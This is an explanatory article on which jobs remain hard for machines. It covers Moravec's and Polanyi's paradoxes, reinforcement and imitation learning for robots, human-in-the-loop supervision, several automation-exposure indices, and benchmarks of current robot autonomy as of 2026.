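# Which jobs remain hard for machines: physical work, the limits of reinforcement learning in robotics, and people in the loop

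## What makes physical work different from office work for a machine?

Physical work is work that moves, shapes or handles material things, such as welding a car body, picking goods off a shelf, cleaning a hospital ward or rewiring a house. Office work here means anything a person can do entirely through a computer. Machines have done some physical work alone for decades. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. But people still do most of the world's cooking, cleaning, building and repair, and the fast recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has been mostly in office work. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) places virtually all of the visible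 progress in activities that can happen inside a computer. Newman noted in September that outsiders could judge general-purpose robots mostly from demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

Driverless taxis and mining trucks are evidence against the common claim that machines cannot completely take over physical work wherever safety is at stake, although most work done by hand supports it. Whether the claim holds depends largely on what counts as work and what counts as a robot.

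### Tasks, jobs and two kinds of robot

A task is one piece of work, such as unloading a box. A job is the bundle of tasks for which an employer pays one worker. Machines take over tasks, and a job disappears only when nobody needs a person for whatever is left of the bundle. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build their economic model on this: automation shifts the weight of the tasks inside an occupation, and workers gain or lose according to their skill at the ones that remain. (The exposure indices that rank occupations by how much of them a machine could do also start from tasks.)

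In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor points out that cranes, excavators and nail guns have taken over so many construction tasks that a given building needs far fewer workers than it did fifty years earlier. Yet this equipment produces nothing without workers to supply control, guidance and judgment. Autor found a similar division of work in warehouses that used robots from Kiva Systems, a company Amazon bought in 2012. The robots carried whole racks of shelves to a packing area, so pickers no longer had to walk to them, but people still handled all the goods.

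Robots vary widely in autonomy, which the ISO standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing", without human intervention. A scripted industrial robot has very little. On a car line, it repeats the same weld thousands of times along a path that an engineer programmed, which works because a fixture holds every car body in the same place. An autonomous robot has to find the seam first and change its movement if the metal has shifted. Both machines count as robots under the standard, which requires only "a degree of autonomy", so the presence of 5 million robots in the world's factories is little evidence of how much unpredictable work machines can do.

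Engineers simplify a factory's surroundings so that inflexible machines can work there, which Autor calls environmental control. In his example, robots install windshields on the assembly line, but technicians replace broken ones. Removing the damaged glass, preparing the frame and fitting a new pane to that particular car required more adaptability than any robot had in 2014.

Repetitive work is not necessarily routine as economists use the term. They call a task routine when someone can write out a complete set of rules for it, however dull or interesting it is. A warehouse picker may reach for objects several thousand times a shift and still not be doing routine work, because each reach is for a different object, lying in a different way.

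### Moravec's paradox and Polanyi's paradox

Two observations, both older than modern machine learning, try to account for the gap between office work and work done by hand.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of one difference in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is fairly easy to get a computer to match an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or even impossible to get it to see and move about as well as a one-year-old. The idea that perceiving and moving are harder for computers than reasoning is called Moravec's paradox.

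*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how computers could do some kinds of reasoning well before they could handle objects reliably. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, but the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, if they succeeded at all. Around 1990, Moravec's university had desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. The only machines that could find and move the actual pieces were complicated and unreliable.

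His explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Since everyone has these skills, nobody notices how remarkable they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems difficult because people are not very good at it.

Moravec estimated from the circuitry of the retina that matching a whole brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected hardware to reach that level within fifty years. A single graphics card now exceeds that figure, but robots still can't use their hands as well as a child can, so computing power cannot have been the only thing missing. Robots' bodies account for some of the shortfall. Newman counts roughly two dozen independent joint movements and some 17,000 touch sensors in a human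 hand. Some robot hands have 27 such movements, and some robot fingertips have thousands of sensors. But as of September 2026, no such sensors withstood heavy use, and no robot hand matched the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that a test would require sampling tasks of every kind and comparing their difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. This selection leaves only the tasks on which people and machines differ, which creates a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. He adds that computer vision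 was a standard example of the paradox until performance at recognising objects jumped around 2012.

Narayanan's objection is a good argument against using the paradox as a forecast. He warns that "robotics is hard" gives false comfort, because a breakthrough could come in robotics as it did in vision. The objection doesn't change what robot hands can do today, and the paradox is safest as a description of where machines have been strong and weak so far.

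"There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the philosopher Michael Polanyi in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which is about human knowledge rather than machines. His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist coordinates a complex pattern of muscular acts to stay upright, but may not know how this works or may be quite wrong about it. Studies of motion can recover some of the acts, but a learner who has practised all the fragments still has to discover the knack of combining them. Instruction is also incomplete, because it relies on an intelligent pupil to fill in what the teacher could not put into words.

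He also pointed out that a person using a stick to feel the way in the dark at first notices it jerking against the palm, but with practice feels the objects at the far end. The same happens in handwork when someone pushes a plug into a socket behind a cupboard. They feel the edge of the socket, but could not report the pressures on their fingers that they used to find it.

Autor gave the name Polanyi's paradox to the difficulty of automating tasks that people perform by tacit knowledge. These tasks are hard to program because a programmer can only write down a procedure that somebody understands explicitly. He prefers this account to Moravec's because it explains both why some tasks are easy to program and why others are hard. Mathematics and logic are straightforward to program because people invented them as formal tools and wrote out the rules. Balance, grip and common sense are evolved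 abilities, and no one knows their rules explicitly.

The obstacle hinders programs that people write by hand. Machine learning attempts what Autor calls "an end-run around it", and there are two main ways to do this for robots.

### Learning to push in a plug

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. For example, a robot arm holding a plug in front of a socket might choose a movement twice a second.

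The *state* is the information the robot has at that moment: its joint angles, the camera image and the force at its wrist. The *action* is the next small movement, such as two millimetres to the left or a gentle push. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, set by a rule an engineer has chosen. Here it is 1 when the plug is fully in and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the program that turns the state into the next action, and it is the part that learns.

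To compare whole attempts, the training program adds up the rewards into a single number, the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9. If the plug goes in on the third action, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and G = 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If it goes in only on the tenth action, G = 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. An attempt that never succeeds has a return of 0.

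Now suppose the engineer also subtracts 0.5 whenever the robot pushes hard enough to risk bending a pin. An attempt that rams the socket on the second action and gets the plug in on the third earns 0 − 0.45 + 0.81 = 0.36, slightly less than ten careful steps earn. With γ at 0.99, the careful attempt earns 0.91 and the rough one 0.49, so the engineer's choice of penalty and γ determines whether the robot learns to be quick or gentle.

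Training begins with a policy that moves the robot more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely in similar states, and those that led to low returns less likely. The goal is the highest average return, because the angle of the plug varies slightly between attempts. Someone must be able to score the result, but no one has to explain how to insert the plug.

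Moravec described much of this in 1991. He imagined household robots with a "pain" system that would make recently chosen actions less likely after a collision, and a "pleasure" system that would make them more likely after a job well done. A robot that kept banging its elbow while chopping beef would gradually switch hands. He thought a later generation would rehearse in simulation before cooking for real. Engineers now do much of their robot training in simulation, and they call the move to a real machine simulation-to-reality transfer.

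Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations. For the plug, a person might guide the arm through two hundred insertions by teleoperation, controlling it directly from a distance, while a computer records each state and the action the person chose. The policy then learns to produce the same action in a similar state. It needs no reward and doesn't have to start by trying actions at random. "You give the robot both the situation and the correct action," Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon explained in Communications of the ACM's *Robot, Teach Thyself!* This takes a large number of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning doesn't require people to provide them, and it may find a method that no demonstrator would have thought of. Engineers often combine the two. Alan Fern of Oregon State University told the magazine that the most effective training starts with imitation,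 to get a basic policy, and then improves it by reinforcement learning.

A policy trained on one plug and one socket may be useless for a door handle. Vision-language-action models are meant to handle a broader range of tasks. They take camera images and an instruction ("plug in the lamp") and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a large model pretrained on vast amounts of images and text, which gives it some grasp of what a lamp is and where sockets tend to be, and then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The model must still learn the movements themselves from robot data, and no collection of robot data yet compares to the text that chatbots learned from.

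Reinforcement learning works on software too, where the conditions are much kinder. Compare the plug with a program that is learning to repair faulty computer code:

- **Free copies of the environment.** Ten thousand copies of a coding exercise cost only computing time. Ten thousand plugs in practice need ten thousand arms.
- **Instant resets.** A computer restores the original file at once. Someone, or some further mechanism, has to pull the plug back out.
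- **Automatic checking.** A test reports whether the repaired code runs. Whether the plug is fully home takes a sensor, or a person who looks.
- **Harmless failure.** A crashed program does no damage. A bad push can break the socket, the robot or a finger.

A simulator restores all four, though only for a simulated plug. On the real one they make every attempt slower, dearer or riskier.

### Two uses for a person in the loop

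In a human-in-the-loop design, a person corrects, approves or takes over from the machine, either during training or at work. In an article in Communications of the ACM, Liu expects people to stay in the loop even as robots learn more by themselves, partly for safety. The same article credits reinforcement learning with greatly reducing the need for a human in the loop. These claims are compatible because a robot can learn without demonstrations and still need someone to watch it.

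During training, the person helps improve the policy. They may demonstrate the insertion, nudge the arm when it drifts off line, or mark an attempt as a success or a failure. Each time they correct the robot or take over from it counts as an intervention. This help can stop once the policy is good enough, and it benefits every robot that runs the policy.

While a robot is working, a person may help it complete the current task, such as putting a plug into a socket, or prevent an accident. They may approve a movement before the robot makes it, or take over by teleoperation when it gets stuck. They may also give remote assistance, which means answering a query the robot sends or suggesting a plan while the robot keeps control of its own movements. This help costs money for as long as the robot needs it, and a factory with a thousand robots needs enough people to cover all of them.

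The same person can supervise a robot and help train it, since a company may record the rescues its operators carry out and train the next policy on them. But a robot that learned from thousands of human demonstrations may work a night shift with nobody watching, while one that taught itself in a simulator may need a supervisor for every hour it runs.

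## Which jobs rank as hardest to automate?

Most researchers who rank occupations by how easily machines could do them start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities involved in about 900 occupations, and seldom observe people at work. They score each task or ability and average the scores for each occupation, so the ranking depends heavily on what the scores measure. For example, pile-driver operators score zero in one index published in 2026 and have the highest score of any occupation in another.

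### Routine tasks and engineering bottlenecks

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane laid the groundwork in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) by separating routine tasks from non-routine ones, and mental work from manual work. They expected computers to replace people at routine tasks of either kind, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and to make people more productive at non-routine mental work. They saw little scope for computers to do either in non-routine manual work, where their examples included cleaning buildings and driving trucks.

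American data from 1960 to 1998 supported them, showing that routine work shrank most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. But their argument covers only machines that follow written rules. Driving through city traffic is still non-routine in their sense, yet driverless taxis do it, relying heavily on machine learning.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University tried to account for machine learning. They identified perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence as "bottlenecks", meaning human abilities that engineers still had trouble reproducing. For perception and manipulation, they used three O*NET measures, all of which apply to a plumber working under a sink: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often a job involves cramped workspaces or awkward positions.

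Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET measures of the bottlenecks to automation, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do these jobs within perhaps a decade or two.

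The first of those decades ended in 2023. US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025, so nowhere near half of all jobs have disappeared. But Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible and expressly did not predict how many jobs would be lost, so this is weaker evidence against their forecast than it seems. Their figures for individual occupations are more informative. Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of automation, which seemed bold in 2013 but seems reasonable now. They gave restaurant cooks 96%, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, cites new US projections that demand for cooks will grow through 2035.

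The 47% figure is high partly because it assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, used surveys of what individual workers did. It estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk, on average across 21 countries, because many people in supposedly automatable occupations also did things that are hard for machines.

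### The RL Feasibility Index

Reinforcement learning (RL) has driven much of the recent progress in language models, but it suits some tasks far better than others. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) ranks occupations by how well RL suits their tasks. For each of 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations, it estimates how feasible it would be to build an environment in which a language model could practise the task and receive a reward for doing it well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the tasks using a long written rubric, writing a justification before each score.

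A task must first pass a physical gate. If it irreducibly needs a body, because it involves manual labour, fine finger movements or moving around, it gets zero and the scoring stops there. Every other task gets a whole number from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns a 1 | What earns a 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the result, and they disagree | A program can check the result with certainty | 4.5 |
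| Simulability | The task needs live markets, or real people with something at stake | The task is already digital and very cheap to copy | 5.4 |
| Observability | Crucial information is tacit or bodily | All the information is available digitally | 5.5 |
| Variability | Every case is unique | Every case has the same structure | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions depend on one another | One step completes the task | 4.4 |
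| Feedback | Signals are rare, late and about the whole result | Signals are immediate and specific to each step | 4.6 |
| Tool access | The software is graphical and allows no scripting | The work is text, code or direct machine commands | 6.1 |
| Tangible output | The quality lies in a process or relationship | The product stands alone and someone can grade it | 6.4 |

With S̄ for the mean of the eight scores, the task's index is

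RL = (S̄ − 1)/9 × 100

so a task with all ones gets 0 and a task with all tens gets 100. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by how important O*NET rates each task to the job.

A hypothetical stockroom job has two equally important tasks, updating the inventory records and lifting boxes onto shelves. If the eight scores for the records total 51, their mean is about 6.4, and the task gets (6.4 − 1)/9 × 100 = 60. Lifting boxes fails the gate and gets 0, so the occupation scores 30. If lifting were twice as important as the records, the occupation would score 20. In practice the weights hardly matter, since weighted and unweighted averages correlate at 0.999.

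An office job could also score 30 if every task in it were a mediocre candidate for RL. But in the stockroom, software might take over all the record-keeping and leave the lifting unchanged. Gao and Huang (2026) make a related criticism of exposure scores in general, which usually place occupations on one smooth scale. They broke 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small actions, scored them on a different automation index, and found two poles. On a scale from 0 to 1, physical actions with tools averaged 0.054, while planning and design averaged 0.499.

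Of the 17,951 tasks in the RL Feasibility Index, 40.7% fail the gate and score zero. Data entry keyers have the highest score of any occupation, at 71. Office and administrative support jobs average 49.2, and construction jobs average 8.2. The construction average is above zero because most of those occupations include at least one task that doesn't require a body, such as keeping records. Dishwashers, stonemasons, floor layers and pile-driver operators have no such tasks and score zero.

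Some jobs in heavy industry score high on RL feasibility, including power plant operators, railroad conductors and aircraft cargo handling supervisors, although earlier indices gave them low exposure to AI. These workers largely monitor and control equipment. They choose from a limited set of actions, instruments show the effect quickly, and a computer can often check whether the outcome was right. None of the eight dimensions directly measures how much harm a mistake would do, though the rubric includes an instruction for the model to consider the stakes. A chemical plant, for example, could be easy to simulate but too dangerous for a program to run unsupervised.

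Some weak evidence suggests that the index predicts hiring. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, job openings fell about 2.9% for each standard deviation of extra RL exposure, relative to less exposed occupations. The estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and most of the decline seems to have happened from late 2024 onwards.

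### What a dishwasher's zero means

A dishwasher's zero means that the job was not assessed, not that robots cannot learn to wash dishes. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink consider only the training of language models in software and explicitly exclude robotics. Their claim that nobody can construct an RL environment for tasks with no digital representation goes too far, because engineers routinely build simulated environments in which robots practise walking and grasping. Dishwashing might score fairly well on some of the eight dimensions, since a sink of plates varies less than most things and a camera can check whether a plate is clean.

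King's College London's announcement of the index, *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026), describes stonemasonry and floor laying as protected from software-based automation. It adds that robotics may be rapidly encroaching on these jobs too. The index cannot show whether this is happening.

The most widely cited exposure index also leaves robots out. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published it in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). Their main measure, β, gives a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. They found that about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

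β correlates with the RL Feasibility Index at 0.88 across occupations, which sounds like strong mutual support. But when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped the tasks that fail their physical gate, the correlation fell to 0.15. The indices agree mostly about which jobs software cannot reach, and disagree about what it can learn elsewhere. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists, for instance, rank high on β and low on RL feasibility, because a language model can help with their writing but nobody can easily simulate or score their decisions. So the high correlation is no evidence that physical jobs are hard for robots. Both indices gave those jobs low scores because neither was about robots.

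Even in office work, actual use can fall far short of exposure. Under β, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are within reach of language models, but Anthropic, Claude's developer, found coverage of just 33% when it examined records of how people use Claude at work.

Governments now publish such rankings too, including the US, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) in August 2026. The bureau uses four levels, from low to very high, and its dataset compares occupations on five outside measures. Plumbers rank near the bottom of several AI rankings, but Nordqvist warns that low exposure does not mean immunity, because software can take over a tradesperson's paperwork and planning long before robots can do the physical work.

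### Rankings that include robots

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) rank pile-driver operators first. They used 78 academic, industry and standards documents to identify 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain, sensing touch and force, and physically assisting people. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O*NET. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and summed them for each ability. The totals were 11.75 for spatial orientation, 7.00 for manual dexterity and 0.31 for written expression.

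An occupation's raw score is the weighted average of these totals. Each ability's weight depends on its importance to the job and the level the job requires. Suppose a job needed only manual dexterity, with a weight of 0.4, and written expression, with a weight of 0.1. Its raw score would be (0.4 × 7.00 + 0.1 × 0.31)/0.5 = 5.66. With the weights swapped, the score would be 1.65. Sartor and colleagues then convert the raw scores into standard deviations above or below the average occupation.

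The result is nearly the reverse of the AI rankings. Of 22 job families, construction and extraction is the least exposed to language models and the most exposed to robotics. The rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is −0.93. Robot exposure is highest in jobs with low pay and low educational requirements, whereas RL feasibility peaks among upper-middle earners. Exceptions include airline pilots, who rank 14th out of 774 occupations for robot exposure.

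This ranking also reverses the role of dexterity. In Frey and Osborne's ranking, needing nimble fingers made a job safer from automation. In Sartor and colleagues' index, it tends to make a job more exposed than writing or talking would, because they told the language model to assume that the robot already had each capability and to ignore cost, reliability and present feasibility. They therefore call the index an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. Hand sewers rank third in exposure, which shows that sewing is the kind of work robots are meant to do, but not whether any robot can do it.

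The researchers acknowledge that their method has trouble with tasks that need several capabilities at once. Pushing a plug into a socket behind a cupboard takes grip, touch and reasoning together, but the index adds up separate ratings. Removing touch and force sensing from the list moved occupations by only 0.4 percentile points on average, the smallest effect of any capability, even though a robot with no sense of touch would be bad at sewing by hand. A second language model produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, with a correlation of 0.98, so the scores don't depend much on which model does the rating, though both models could be making the same mistakes.

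Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) starts instead from how well existing robots can perform job tasks. As of September 2026, robots could do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which take up 34% of all working hours, but Anthropic adds that they can do most of these tasks only in limited settings. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains that Anthropic's index distinguishes between places designed around robots, such as assembly lines, fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as roads. A task counts towards the three-quarters even if robots can only do it on an assembly line. Fitting windshields would therefore count, because the factory robots that Autor described can do it, although those robots could not replace a broken windshield in a customer's car.

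The index also scores each task in a job separately. A robot with cameras can weld, but 최 reports that automating the rest of a welder's work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Across the economy, robots were cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Truck driving and warehouse work rank high in both Anthropic's index and the one by Sartor and colleagues, but repair work does not rank high in both. Installation and repair jobs are 0.92 standard deviations above average in potential robot exposure, yet Anthropic found that current robots can do little of the work in general repair or nursing, even in highly controlled environments. General repair and nursing are better candidates for the hardest physical jobs to automate than the jobs at the bottom of the RL Feasibility Index, because Anthropic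 has at least compared them with what robots can do. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models could do about 80% of all work by time, and that the rest is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack.

All of these rankings describe jobs as Americans do them. The *Global Automation Atlas* scores 18,797 tasks for each of 124 countries, because the same task may be worth automating in one economy but not in another.

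### Dull, dirty and dangerous work

Robotics researchers use the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" for the jobs that machines should take over. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues at the Robotics and AI Institute studied what their field means by it. They collected 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase, and extracted every passage where it appeared. Only 25 papers (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) named specific jobs, most often pilot, soldier and farmer. Others gave examples as broad as "home care".

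Nakajima and colleagues then reviewed social science research on work to find better definitions. Dangerous work causes injury or a risk of harm. This can be partly measured, but by some estimates official records miss up to 70% of injuries. Dirty work carries a physical, social or moral stigma, so it can include the work of prison officers and debt collectors, which may not be physically dirty. Dull work is repetitive and gives the worker little autonomy. Outsiders often misjudge which jobs are dull, so Nakajima and colleagues argue that researchers should ask the people who do them. In their example, a visitor to an electrician's workshop might mistake quiet concentration for boredom.

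They applied these definitions to refuse collection. In the US, collectors' rate of injury and illness is 3.6 times the national average, and the public gives the job low prestige. In a government survey, 57% of collectors said they continually made repetitive motions, and only 39% said they were free to decide their own tasks, priorities or goals. The job therefore seems to be dull, dirty and dangerous. But in other studies, collectors named variety as one of the job's most attractive features. In a day they may inspect the truck, drive it, coordinate with the crew, lift bins and bags, spot wrongly sorted rubbish, and unload at the end of the route.

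A job that feels dull to the person doing it can still be hard to automate, because the objects and surroundings may vary a lot. A garbage collector, like a warehouse picker, repeats similar movements in changing conditions. At each house the bags have a different shape and the parked cars are in a different place. Repetition does make automation easier to some extent. *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace*, an index of where employers could use robots that work beside people, ranks jobs with repetitive physical tasks as having the highest potential.

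Refuse trucks show how automating the dull part of a job can affect the rest of it. To prevent back injuries, US safety researchers recommend trucks with a mechanical side arm that picks up and empties the bins. The arm does the heavy lifting, but it also removes much of the job's variety and the company of a crew. The RAI Institute wants engineers to make jobs safer "without making them terrible in a different way". The truck still needs one worker to drive it and aim the arm with a joystick.

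## What can robots do on their own today?

Anthropic's estimate that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks includes tasks that a robot can do only on an assembly line. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a stricter test. For each of 14 tasks, it examines how often the best robot succeeds, how fast it works, and whether it still succeeds with new objects or in a new place. It counts only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which rules out most of the world's 5 million industrial robots.

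They sorted the tasks into five levels of readiness. At the *early research stage*, robots have demonstrated only parts of the task. *Significant limits in lab* means they have demonstrated individual skills, but under severe constraints. A task is *validated in lab* when robots can do most of it fairly reliably in a controlled setting, so a company might consider using them. *Pilot deployment* means real use in a limited area or role. *Production deployment* means robots do the task commercially, meet the field's standards for safety and quality, and have proved to be worth their cost.

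In February 2026, only four of the 14 tasks had reached a pilot or production, and three of those four consisted mostly of moving from place to place. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only picking and placing goods in warehouses had got out of the laboratory. Nine of the 14 show the range:

| Task | Level in February 2026 | Success rate | Speed against a person | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
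| Picking and stowing mixed goods | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in workplaces built around robots |
| Delivering food | Pilot | No figure, but apparently high | About 7 km/h on wheels | Only inside small zones |
| Sorting parcels | Validated in lab | About 95% | 4 times slower | None shown |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | 5 times slower on towels, 10 on jeans | New garments in a new home |
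| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | No figure; first tries often fail | Slow | New homes and objects |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | About 52% across one company's test tasks | 3 to 5 times slower | None shown |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Nobody has tried the full task | 27 seconds per plug in easier settings | None shown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Nobody has tried the full task | No figure | None shown |
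| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Nobody has tried the full task | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None shown |

Most of these success rates come from the companies that make the robots, and what counts as success differs from row to row. The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, who thought it might be as high as 99.9%.

Rivière and Denain estimate that the typical robot is 3 to 10 times slower than a person, but they don't regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Twenty hours is two and a half ordinary shifts, which is only enough to make up for a robot that is 2.5 times slower. Speed matters less in a home, since the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

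### Moving is easier than handling

Robots are better at navigation than manipulation, largely because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can usually cross a room even if it strays ten centimetres from its path, but a robot hand that far off will miss the glass it is reaching for. Vehicles and drones also have no grip to control, and what they learn in simulation carries over more reliably to the real machine.

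Driverless mining trucks are one of the most mature examples. By early 2026, thousands of autonomous haul trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu were running around the clock in remote mines with minimal human oversight. A haul truck can easily kill someone, so danger alone does not make a human driver necessary. It helps that a mine is private land, where the operator decides who else may use the roads.

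Other robots navigate places where people can't control the surroundings. Hydrus, a small submersible that costs $45,000, films pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres without a diver or a pilot. Its maker, Advanced Navigation, says it cuts the cost of some inspections by up to 75%. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, where nobody on Earth could have steered it because radio signals take minutes to arrive. The sea and the Martian air are harsh but mostly empty, and neither robot had to pick anything up.

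Robots have more trouble on city streets. Wheeled delivery robots in Japan and legged ones in the UK bring meals to paying customers, but only within small zones, and the wheeled ones occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Inside buildings, robots slow down when they have to use their hands. Aethon's hospital carts travel between floors by themselves, but research robots that press lift buttons with an arm take at least five times as long as a person. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics can carry a rubbish bag out of a building by lift, but it works at about a tenth of human speed and can't tie the bag because it has only one arm.

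### Picking, sorting and folding

Amazon's Vulcan is a warehouse robot arm that takes goods out of fabric storage pods and stows them into compartments. It adjusts its grip to handle a book, a bottle or a bag of sweets. It makes each movement at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Amazon runs it in an area without people, and the arm can reach only a short way up, down or sideways. In 2025, the company still described Vulcan as a beta version.

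Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt, apparently faster than people do. It is on the market and costs between $300,000 and $500,000. An employee still has to bring it to the right container.

The uncertainty about reliability matters a great deal at warehouse volumes. If a robot makes 3,000 picks in an eight-hour shift with 99% reliability, it fails 30 times, or about once every 16 minutes, so someone has to stay close by. At 99.9%, it fails three times, and one person could look after many robots.

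In February, robots were further from being able to sort parcels, though the work looks just as repetitive. The US company Figure published an uncut hour of video of one of its humanoid robots working at a conveyor belt. The robot turned each parcel so that a scanner could read the barcode, pushed cardboard boxes along briskly, and flattened soft packages more gently. It handled about 95% of the parcels correctly and recovered from its mistakes without long stoppages. It was about four times slower than an average worker, so in a 20-hour day it would sort as many parcels as one person does in five hours.

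DYNA Robotics has the best evidence that a robot can keep up a dull manual task. In one test, its robot folded more than 850 napkins over 24 hours without human intervention, with a success rate of 99.4%. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. That seems inconsistent with the count, because 850 napkins in a day is about one every 100 seconds, which would mean a person needs a minute to fold a napkin, and that is surely too long. The commercial results are more persuasive. At Monster Laundry, DYNA's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, about 2,200 a day, and 99% passed the quality check.

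Folding is equally dull in a home and a commercial laundry, but a robot in the commercial laundry has far less variation to handle. A commercial laundry gets thousands of towels in a few known sizes. A family's laundry also includes inside-out T-shirts, which took one of Physical Intelligence's robots about 20 times as long to fold as they would take a person.

### Cabling, furniture and cooking

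Robots can push in plugs when they can see and reach the socket. In one experiment, a robot succeeded every time with four rigid connectors, including USB and HDMI. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs, and says they work at human speed with 99% reliability. This is harder because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. But a desktop computer's case is cramped and dark, unlike a battery pack lying open on a production line, and the robot has to thread each cable past other parts to a socket it may not be able to see. No robot had attempted the whole job by February.

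Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door and a lockbox without force sensors, after training on recorded demonstrations. The man who devised the test had expected that turning a key would require a sense of touch. "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators," he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The result weakens the popular explanation that robots are clumsy because they lack touch. However, the robot succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across the tasks in his challenge, and it took about five times as long as a person on the key task. It also turned the key to the right angle before it could see the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those two locks, whereas a locksmith's robot would need to open unfamiliar ones.

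Furniture assembly combines such skills, and the robot has to use them in the right order. In the closest attempt, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person drove in all the screws. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

In cooking, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows because some steps, such as boiling pasta, can't be undone. Robot arms from the company Zippy fry meat for professional chefs at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. Other robots have made an omelette or a peanut butter sandwich. By February, no robot except single-purpose machines had made a salad or a pasta dish, and none had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

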